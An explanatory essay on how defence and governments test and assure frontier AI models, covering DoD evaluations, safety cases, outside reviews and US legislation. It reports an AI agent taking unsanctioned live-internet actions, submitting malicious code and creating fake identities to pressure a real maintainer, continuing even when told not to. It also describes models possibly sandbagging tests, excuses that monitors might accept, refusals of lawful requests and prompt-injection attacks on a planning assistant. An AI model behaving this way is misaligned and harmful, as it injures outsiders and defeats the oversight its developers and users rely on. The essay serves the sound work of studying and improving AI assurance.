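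Testers should count refusals separately. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An army's reports could easily trigger refusals too, for instance if one describes a chemical attack. The test set should include such reports, because silently skipping a report is more dangerous than openly refusing to process it.

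Red-teamers should also attack the assistant, for example through prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a model reads. An enemy who knows that the headquarters uses a language model could leave a document where soldiers will find it, with a line telling the model not to mention a particular bridge. Testers can put such lines into some of the test bundles of documents and compare the summaries with those of the clean versions. With automated attacks, they can easily check every new model against known tricks, but people still have to look for new ones.

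The last step is a trial with planners. Testers give two groups the same reports, one with the assistant and one without, and ask each planner to choose a route for a supply convoy. The main measure is how many planners in each group send the convoy over the collapsed bridge. If 10 per cent make the mistake without the assistant and 5 per cent with it, the testers need about 435 independent decisions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Most headquarters could not run a trial that large, so a smaller one would mainly be useful for spotting problems, such as planners who stop opening the original reports.

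Testing task by task also cannot keep up with the number of agents on GenAI.mil. Spending one day on each of just 100,000 agents would take 400 testers a working year. The DoD could instead group agents by what they can do. An agent that only drafts text for its owner might need a light check, while one that can send messages or change records would have to pass tests of those actions before use.

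### What the DoD has asked for and what it has shown

The fullest public description of how the DoD tests a frontier model comes from a lawsuit and relies on evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not dispute. Before the DoD approves a new Claude model for operational use, the department and outside cloud providers test its security and evaluate it independently. The evaluators give the model prompts that mimic real work, then compare its answers with those of other models and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. The design is sensible, but the description does not include the tasks, the pass marks or the results.

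In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a more systematic way to test models. The request for tests of human-AI teams mentioned earlier was part of this programme, MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the programme consists of an evaluation harness and a set of benchmarks for government work at unclassified, secret and top secret levels. The harness is software that runs any supplier's model through the same tests and scores it, including on networks with no outside connection.

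The officials asked bidders for a method that covers the whole life of a benchmark. The method must break a complex capability into measurable tasks, set a baseline, and resist gaming by suppliers who tune their models to the test. The test harness should also take in new models automatically and test them with hostile prompts. Peck adds that the results must make clear what counts as a good score. A headquarters can do little with a score of 87 unless someone has worked out what that score means for its own task.

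Bids were due on 24 March, less than two weeks after the request. No award or results appear to be public. The plan addresses the main weaknesses of commercial benchmarks, but even with a shared harness, planners would have to list the critical facts in each bundle of reports.

Critics had been asking for this kind of system. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argued that the DoD lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses, and proposed a central hub led by the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* likewise identifies poor evaluation as the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI.

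Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, went further. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she argued that four commercial models would probably not meet the usual defence thresholds for critical military settings. She said this soon after the 2025 cuts to DOT&E, and models have improved a great deal since. Her objection still holds for any critical use where nobody has set a threshold or run the tests. It is weaker for the planning assistant, because its users can check a summary against the reports.

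The CDAO's 2024 guidance on generative AI is now largely obsolete, because Hegseth's January 2026 strategy requires the office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his directives. The Department of War also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and made them a primary criterion for buying models. A model could score well on objectivity and still omit an important detail from a summary. The strategy's seven leading projects, one of which develops agents for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes, were due to hold their first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status.

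Civil bodies can do some of the testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards institute NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test frontier models. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If suppliers have not seen those data, the scores will be more credible than those from public benchmarks. In June, the UK defence ministry was still only planning to explore rapid evaluations with the AI Security Institute.

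This division of labour makes sense for weaknesses that a model shows across different uses. If civil testers find that a model readily obeys instructions hidden in documents, an army can reject it before assembling any reports for its own tests. A good civil result saves less work, because the army still has to test the assistant with its own kinds of report, many of which it could not share with a civil laboratory.

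### The dispute over Claude's permitted uses

A supplier may also have views on which tasks its model is fit for. Anthropic's contract terms for the DoD allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about using Claude on GenAI.mil, the DoD asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

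Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for weapons that select and engage targets without a human, and that the DoD had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve their reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the DoD makes military decisions and may choose another supplier.

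The DoD held that the law should set the limits. Hegseth's strategy requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". At a meeting on 24 February he told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

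Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a meeting in December 2025, when Anthropic's leaders said the DoD would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could reasonably object to having to make that call. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

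The designation led to two rulings under two different laws:

- In August, the federal court in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation before it was arbitrary. The judge noted that Anthropic can't see the DoD's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it is deployed. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.
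- In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the DoD "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from performing authorised tasks, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported. The DoD could therefore go on removing Claude from its systems.

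On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear its case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

Testing could settle only part of this dispute. The DoD could run trials to find out whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon, instead of taking the supplier's word, but neither side has published any. It is mainly for lawmakers to decide whether the government should analyse Americans' data on a huge scale, and Anthropic's objection to this would be stronger if a model could do it without error.

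Sabotage by a supplier is harder to test for. The facts in the California ruling largely rule out a supplier switching off a deployed model, but a supplier could train a restriction into the next version. Ordinary tests would probably reveal a model that refuses a whole class of tasks, but they might well miss a hidden rule triggered only by a rare signal. Tests have this limitation for every supplier's model, so the DoD's case against Anthropic in particular depends on how far it trusts the company.

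Both sides had less control than they implied. Anthropic's limits were only contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see whether the DoD kept to them. The DoD can remove limits from a contract, but a model may still refuse lawful requests because of its training, and the department will discover this only by testing. The phrase "lawful operational use" in the May agreements would not stop a headquarters from asking its planning assistant to recommend targets, so someone in the department has to notice the change in use and order new tests.

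## Safety cases and outside audits for frontier models

The headquarters can test a planning assistant on its own reports, but it cannot easily check broader claims about the underlying model, such as that the model would not help a novice attack a power grid and would not harm outsiders while carrying out a task. For such claims it depends largely on the developer. Since 2024, researchers and developers have tried to set out the reasoning behind these claims in safety cases, a method engineers already use for aircraft and nuclear plants.

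*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that both companies and regulators should use safety cases. They are attractive partly because a developer can support the same claim with new evidence as models and safeguards change. Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could already write rudimentary cases, but that cases for future systems would probably need research breakthroughs.

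In the same year, Clymer and colleagues identified four types of argument for a safety case. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a given harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that it would behave well even though it could cause the harm (trustworthiness). The fourth type, deference, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that the developer has good reason to trust.

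In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument for cyber attacks. Several of them worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI).

### How the inability argument works

The developer starts with a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, someone without technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The AI model gives serious "uplift" if it lets this person work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers should assess the easiest dangerous attacks first, because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

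Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so testers use proxy tasks. These are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The testers set a threshold based on what apprentices can do without AI, give the model good tools and instructions, and compare its score with the threshold. The argument then has three steps:

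1. If the model could give serious uplift, it would reach the threshold.
2. It did not reach the threshold.
3. Therefore, it cannot give serious uplift.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so a critic has to dispute one of them. Goemans and colleagues list many possible defeaters, including those in the table.

| Part of the argument | What the developer must show | What could defeat it |
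|---|---|---|
| Risk model | No easier dangerous attack exists | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | The challenges need the same skills as a real attack | The developer may pick tasks at which its model is poor |
| Threshold | The pass mark matches an apprentice's ability | Volunteers in a study may try less hard than real attackers |
| Test result | The testers brought out the model's full ability | Attackers may have better tools or data, or the model may deliberately underperform |

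If the model fails all 40 challenges in a test and the results are independent, the zero-failure rule, used in reverse, supports only the claim that the model would solve fewer than about 7 per cent of such challenges. An attacker with a 7 per cent chance of success against each of 50 similar targets would have about a 97 per cent chance of breaking into at least one. Automated agents make repeated attempts easy, so a threshold based on one person's skill may be too lenient. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of uplift needs to cover more frequent and larger attacks as well as more skilful ones.

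Testers cannot list new kinds of attack in advance, so the template instead requires the developer to watch for them after release and be ready to withdraw the model. But the harm may happen before anyone responds, and the developer has a strong financial reason to keep the model on sale. If the developer has published the model's weights (its learned numbers), it cannot withdraw the copies that other people hold.

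### When a model passes the tests

Once a model reaches the threshold, the second step of the argument is false, and the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe. This doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the challenges may be easier than real attacks.

A developer can replace tests its models already pass with harder ones, but a better model may soon pass those too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to show whether they are below a dangerous level. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but it needed other evidence to support that rating.

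A control argument uses evidence about safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and limits on what a model can access. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by researchers from AISI and elsewhere, outlines one for an AI agent working inside a company. A red team creates a version of the agent that tries to steal data, and testers measure how often the safeguards stop it. The developer has to show that the red team's version is at least as good at stealing data as the real agent would be, but doesn't have to show that the real agent is well behaved.

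A trustworthiness argument concerns how the model will use its abilities, including when nobody is watching. Good behaviour in tests helps, but the developer also needs a reason to expect the same behaviour outside the tests. Deferring to AI advisers doesn't avoid this problem, because the developer must first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several of these approaches in its section on misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. The company makes an inability argument, claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. The report includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

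Several arguments are better than one if they fail for different reasons, but here a single mistake could weaken more than one of them. If the models are better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic thinks, tests of their abilities and of their conduct could both give misleading results. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities and more frequent awareness of evaluations among the section's limitations.

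### What METR was allowed to see

A developer that writes its own safety case has the same incentive as the Nimrod's contractors to conclude that the system is safe. Outside reviewers can help if they see the evidence and can publish their disagreements. METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with different levels of access.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, agreed that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, concluding that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) then reviewed proposed changes and expected Anthropic to publish a revised version, so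 the review may have improved the argument.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much narrower access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But someone who reads only the developer's report can find gaps in its reasoning more easily than evidence it left out.

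METR had far more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

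METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

This access mattered because Anthropic's public report expressed less uncertainty than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", but added in the private version that exceeding this factor seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's overall estimate was about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

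The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, and METR could at least describe what was missing. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, which would allow a second check without giving the information to competitors.

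METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaping their developers' control. Reviewing them together makes it easier to notice when one company lacks a safeguard the others have.

### The July 2026 test incident

In July 2026, AISI tested what seven models could do in cyber attacks, using 122 runs on simulated networks. It gave the models open internet access, which is no longer its standard practice, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

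AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 out of 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

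AISI accepted part of the blame. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted limits. But agents took unsanctioned actions even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated "personas", so an obvious explanation was that it had honestly mistaken real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by restarting the task just before the model submitted its malicious code, with another program imitating the internet. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 clues or statements that the maintainer was a real person with no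 part in the exercise.

With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. In this experiment, the model's answers about what was wrong were a poor guide to what it did, so they would have been weak support for a developer's argument that the model was trustworthy.

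The model's written reasoning was unreliable too. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of invalid justification across the models they questioned, all used to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. They think Mythos 5 was probably biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task.

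This weakens control arguments that rely on monitoring a model's reasoning, because a monitor may accept a model's bad excuse. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident for this reason. It had already identified biased reasoning and recklessness in incidents during its cyber tests.

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs. Those runs repeated each scenario three times, so a cautious tester would count only 100 independent results, enough to support a claim that the rate in similar scenarios is below about 3 per cent.

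Even that figure may be too favourable, because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but the reasoning of newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

Bad results can also be harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody would be hurt. But Mythos 5 made the same assumption about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

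AISI investigated its own incident, and Anthropic assessed its own model and shared findings with AISI. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts. AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate accounts in October. AISI is giving METR access for an independent review, which METR does not appear to have published yet.

### Warnings from safety engineers

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, had warned about some of these problems in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They worried that AI developers defined the system too narrowly, did not explain clearly enough which risks were tolerable, and lacked theories that could justify confidence in a model's behaviour. They also pointed out that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that using more everyday methods does not make those methods rigorous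 enough.

The July incident supports the first warning. The outcome depended on AISI's network settings, its monitoring and a faulty prompt, as well as on Mythos 5. A human maintainer who had never agreed to take part stopped the malicious code. A safety case that covered only the model would have left out most of these factors.

Goemans and colleagues had already partly answered the warning about tolerable risk. They expressed their threshold in words because nobody could yet reliably compare a frontier model's risk with a numerical limit, and a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence allowed. That choice is honest, but it makes the final judgement harder to challenge, because two reviewers can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk is "low" or "very low".

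*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral training centre for safe AI, addresses similar concerns with methods from safety-critical industries. It works through a case about dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developer. Such methods can expose a missing hazard or an unsupported step, but they cannot by themselves supply the theory that Bloomfield and Rushby found lacking. No detailed reply on that point appears to be public.

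### Audit levels and state laws

METR's reviews show that "independent review" can mean anything from reading one document to spending eleven weeks inside a company. In January 2026, AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes audits of frontier AI, proposed a scale to make the difference clear. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend the first level as a general baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels need further research.

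A buyer could learn from a label like this how thoroughly the auditors examined the model, but not whether it is safe. A thorough audit may find serious problems that a superficial one would miss. METR's November work was unusually deep, but it was far from the top level because it had an end date and relied on Anthropic's cooperation.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit, which checks a system's results, usually after release, from assurance, which is continuous and also examines how people built the system. They tried their assurance process on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but neither system raises the problem of a model that may behave differently when tested.

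All these reviews of frontier models have been voluntary. Three American states now impose duties on large developers, and Illinois is the first to require annual independent audits. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | In effect from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
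| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Duties similar to New York's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. California and New York rely mainly on what developers disclose. Disclosure lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published promises, but it might not have revealed the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates. An auditor would need access to the private estimates to find such a difference.

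The Illinois audits could add a great deal, depending on what the auditors can see and what standard they apply. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could pass a company whose framework is weak. An auditor who finds a serious problem also needs to be able to report it. If publishing the full findings would reveal dangerous or commercially sensitive details, the auditor could send them to the state and publish a summary that the company cannot edit.

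## Which parts of defence assurance would carry over to frontier models

The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 will need a standard to audit against, but so far each developer mostly writes its own framework. Defence assurance is an obvious place to look for a better one. Armed forces have long bought dangerous equipment from companies keen to sell it, and they have learned to ask for a stated use, an independent test, a written argument, a signature and control over later changes. All five work partly because armed forces can refuse delivery. A frontier model sold to the public has millions of separate customers, and the people it harms may not be among them.

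### A stated use with limits

The navy can restrict its classifier to charted waters 10 to 50 metres deep because it owns the vessel, trains the crew and can discipline a captain who ignores the limit. The limit also keeps testing manageable, since testers only have to cover mines found in those waters.

The developer of a public model can list permitted uses but has much less power to enforce them. A student, an engineer at the water company and an attacker might all use the same words to ask how a computer worm shut down a pumping station. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would require developers to publish the intended uses and restrictions of each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Publishing this information would help honest customers but would not prevent others from misusing the model.

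Splitting the responsibility between customer and developer would recover much of the benefit. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters could define that use and test for it, as the army headquarters does with its planning assistant. The developer would be responsible for harms that no single customer can check for, such as help with cyber attacks, and would list them in advance. Testers can work from such a list, although nobody can be sure it is complete.

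### A tester independent of the developer

DOT&E approves the test plans of major programmes and reports the results to Congress, even if they embarrass the Pentagon. A frontier developer usually decides whether to admit reviewers and what to show them, and Anthropic could have vetoed one of METR's reviews.

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. They settled these dates with a White House task force whose vice chairs include Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline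 by signing a contract for a very small audit.

An independent auditor would need a legal right of access, funding that the developer cannot withdraw and freedom to publish a bad result. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

It is less clear who the outsiders should be. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for governing frontier AI, said that with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warned that a government check is only as strong as the agency's capacity. DOT&E's recent history supports that warning, since one order halved its staff without changing its legal duties.

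### An argument the developer must defend

The safety case has already carried over furthest. Developers publish risk reports, and researchers have written templates for frontier safety cases. But in British defence, an unanswered objection can stop a delivery, because a supplier needs an acceptable safety case before the authorities will approve a new system. When METR found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not support its conclusion, nothing obliged the company to stop selling its models.

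The argument will matter as much as it does in defence only if somebody can reject it and a missed deadline does not count as approval. Suppose an agency has 20 reviewers and each review occupies four of them for six weeks. The agency can then complete about 43 reviews a year. If five developers each release a model every month, 60 models a year will need review, and about 17 of them will go on sale unreviewed if the law treats a missed deadline as approval. A developer could also submit its weakest case in a busy month to make it more likely to go unreviewed.

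### A named person who accepts the risk

Military sign-off matters because the person who signs belongs to the organisation that will use the system and can lose their career over the decision. In US programmes, a user representative must also agree before anyone accepts a serious safety risk.

A chief executive who releases a public model accepts a risk mostly on behalf of strangers, and nobody represents them. A government official might represent them, but it isn't always clear which one. After the Commerce Department effectively shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026, a congressional letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access. Defence has gaps too, as Kane and Chaudhry point out that Memorandum 11 does not name an office to carry out assurance or direct any money to the work.

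One solution would be to require two signatures. An executive would sign that the evidence was complete, with penalties for leaving out bad results, and a named official would accept the remaining risk to the public. The official's incentives would favour refusal, because people would blame her for a disaster and probably give her little credit for a useful model. She should therefore have to publish her reasons whether she approves or refuses a model.

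### Control over updates

The navy can keep using the classifier it tested until it has tested the next one. Members of the public usually can't keep using an older model, because a developer can replace the model behind its service for everybody at once. This also lets the developer block a newly discovered way around the model's safeguards for every user the same day, while a navy may have to wait for its vessels to return to port before updating them.

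An approval for a public model should apply to a particular version, including its safeguards. Developers would have to give notice of material changes and have them tested before release. They could make urgent safety fixes immediately and test them afterwards.

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can then try to train away its safeguards. Testers would have to do all their work before release, and should also test versions they have deliberately retrained to be dangerous.

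### Who can refuse on the public's behalf

The lack of a single buyer for frontier models does not rule out defence-style assurance. Airline passengers do not negotiate with aircraft manufacturers, but a regulator refuses unsafe designs on their behalf. For frontier models, a government has to provide the power to refuse, and the US has tried several ways of doing so.

Purchasing is the mildest option. A government can use its contracts to demand test access, fixed versions and notice of changes to the model, and the public may benefit if the company sells everyone the same model. This works only on companies that want the contract, and it covers only what the buyer cares about. The DoD has mostly used its contract terms to widen the range of permitted uses. Kane and Chaudhry add that it went from one to eight approved suppliers on its most highly classified networks without expanding its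 evaluation capacity to match. A health department with the same bargaining power might ask for very different evidence.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, goes beyond the government's own purchases. It directs officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

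The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not meet the definition. An article in Just Security welcomed the idea of early review but objected that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer who chooses not to take part.

### What happened in June

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from everyone.

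The government was concerned that people had reported ways around the models' safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Commerce Department allowed a limited return about two weeks later, after the company had addressed the risks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls completely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

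On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to compulsory licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, reached the same conclusion in June.

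The export controls were a fast and effective substitute for a buyer's refusal. The government stopped a release, and the developer improved its safeguards within three weeks. But a navy that refuses a vessel can point to a requirement and a failed test, and the government published neither. The head of the export-control bureau told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal basis is also uncertain. It is unclear whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user's question, an issue raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. If a court decided that it does not, the government could lose much of this power.

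Critics disagree more about how the government used its power than about the power itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary, but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He warns that without these limits, an administration could secretly give only one political party early access.

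### Secrecy and waivers

Officials finished the framework for early access in August but did not publish it. In October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Ropes & Gray (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the classified threshold, and that the public has no chance to comment on it.

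Some secrecy is sensible because a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. But people exposed to a public model lack the access to test results that a commander has when relying on a military classifier. The government could publish the pass mark, the number of tests and the verdict so that outsiders could judge how much assurance a pass provides, while keeping the successful prompts secret.

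A civil system that copied defence could also copy its waivers. The Barrier Removal Board can drop any test that the law does not require, and a civil agency under pressure to approve a popular model might do the same. This is a good reason for the law to require testing and a published verdict. It should not specify the tests themselves, because they will become outdated within months.

### The bills before Congress

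Three bills would give the power to block releases a firmer legal basis. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law by early December.

| Bill | Who tests | Control over releases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release | Most measures start only after 18 months |
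| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release | The government relies on other people's tests |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE bill, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), comes closest to defence practice. Its evaluators would test models before public release and also before a company used them internally, because an AI agent can do harm inside the company that built it. The bill would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, a power with no real counterpart in defence procurement.

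Under the bill, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start a year and a half later. Until then, the government could stop a model without having the new standards to judge it by, much as it did in June.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Defence buyers need such a rule less because they can set terms in a contract, but a third party whose network an agent attacks has no contract to rely on. The Institute for Security and Technology considered liability the hardest part of the blueprint it reviewed, because lawmakers still have to turn a general principle into a workable standard. Liability also applies only after the harm has happened, and a company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

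### Should frontier models meet safety-critical thresholds?

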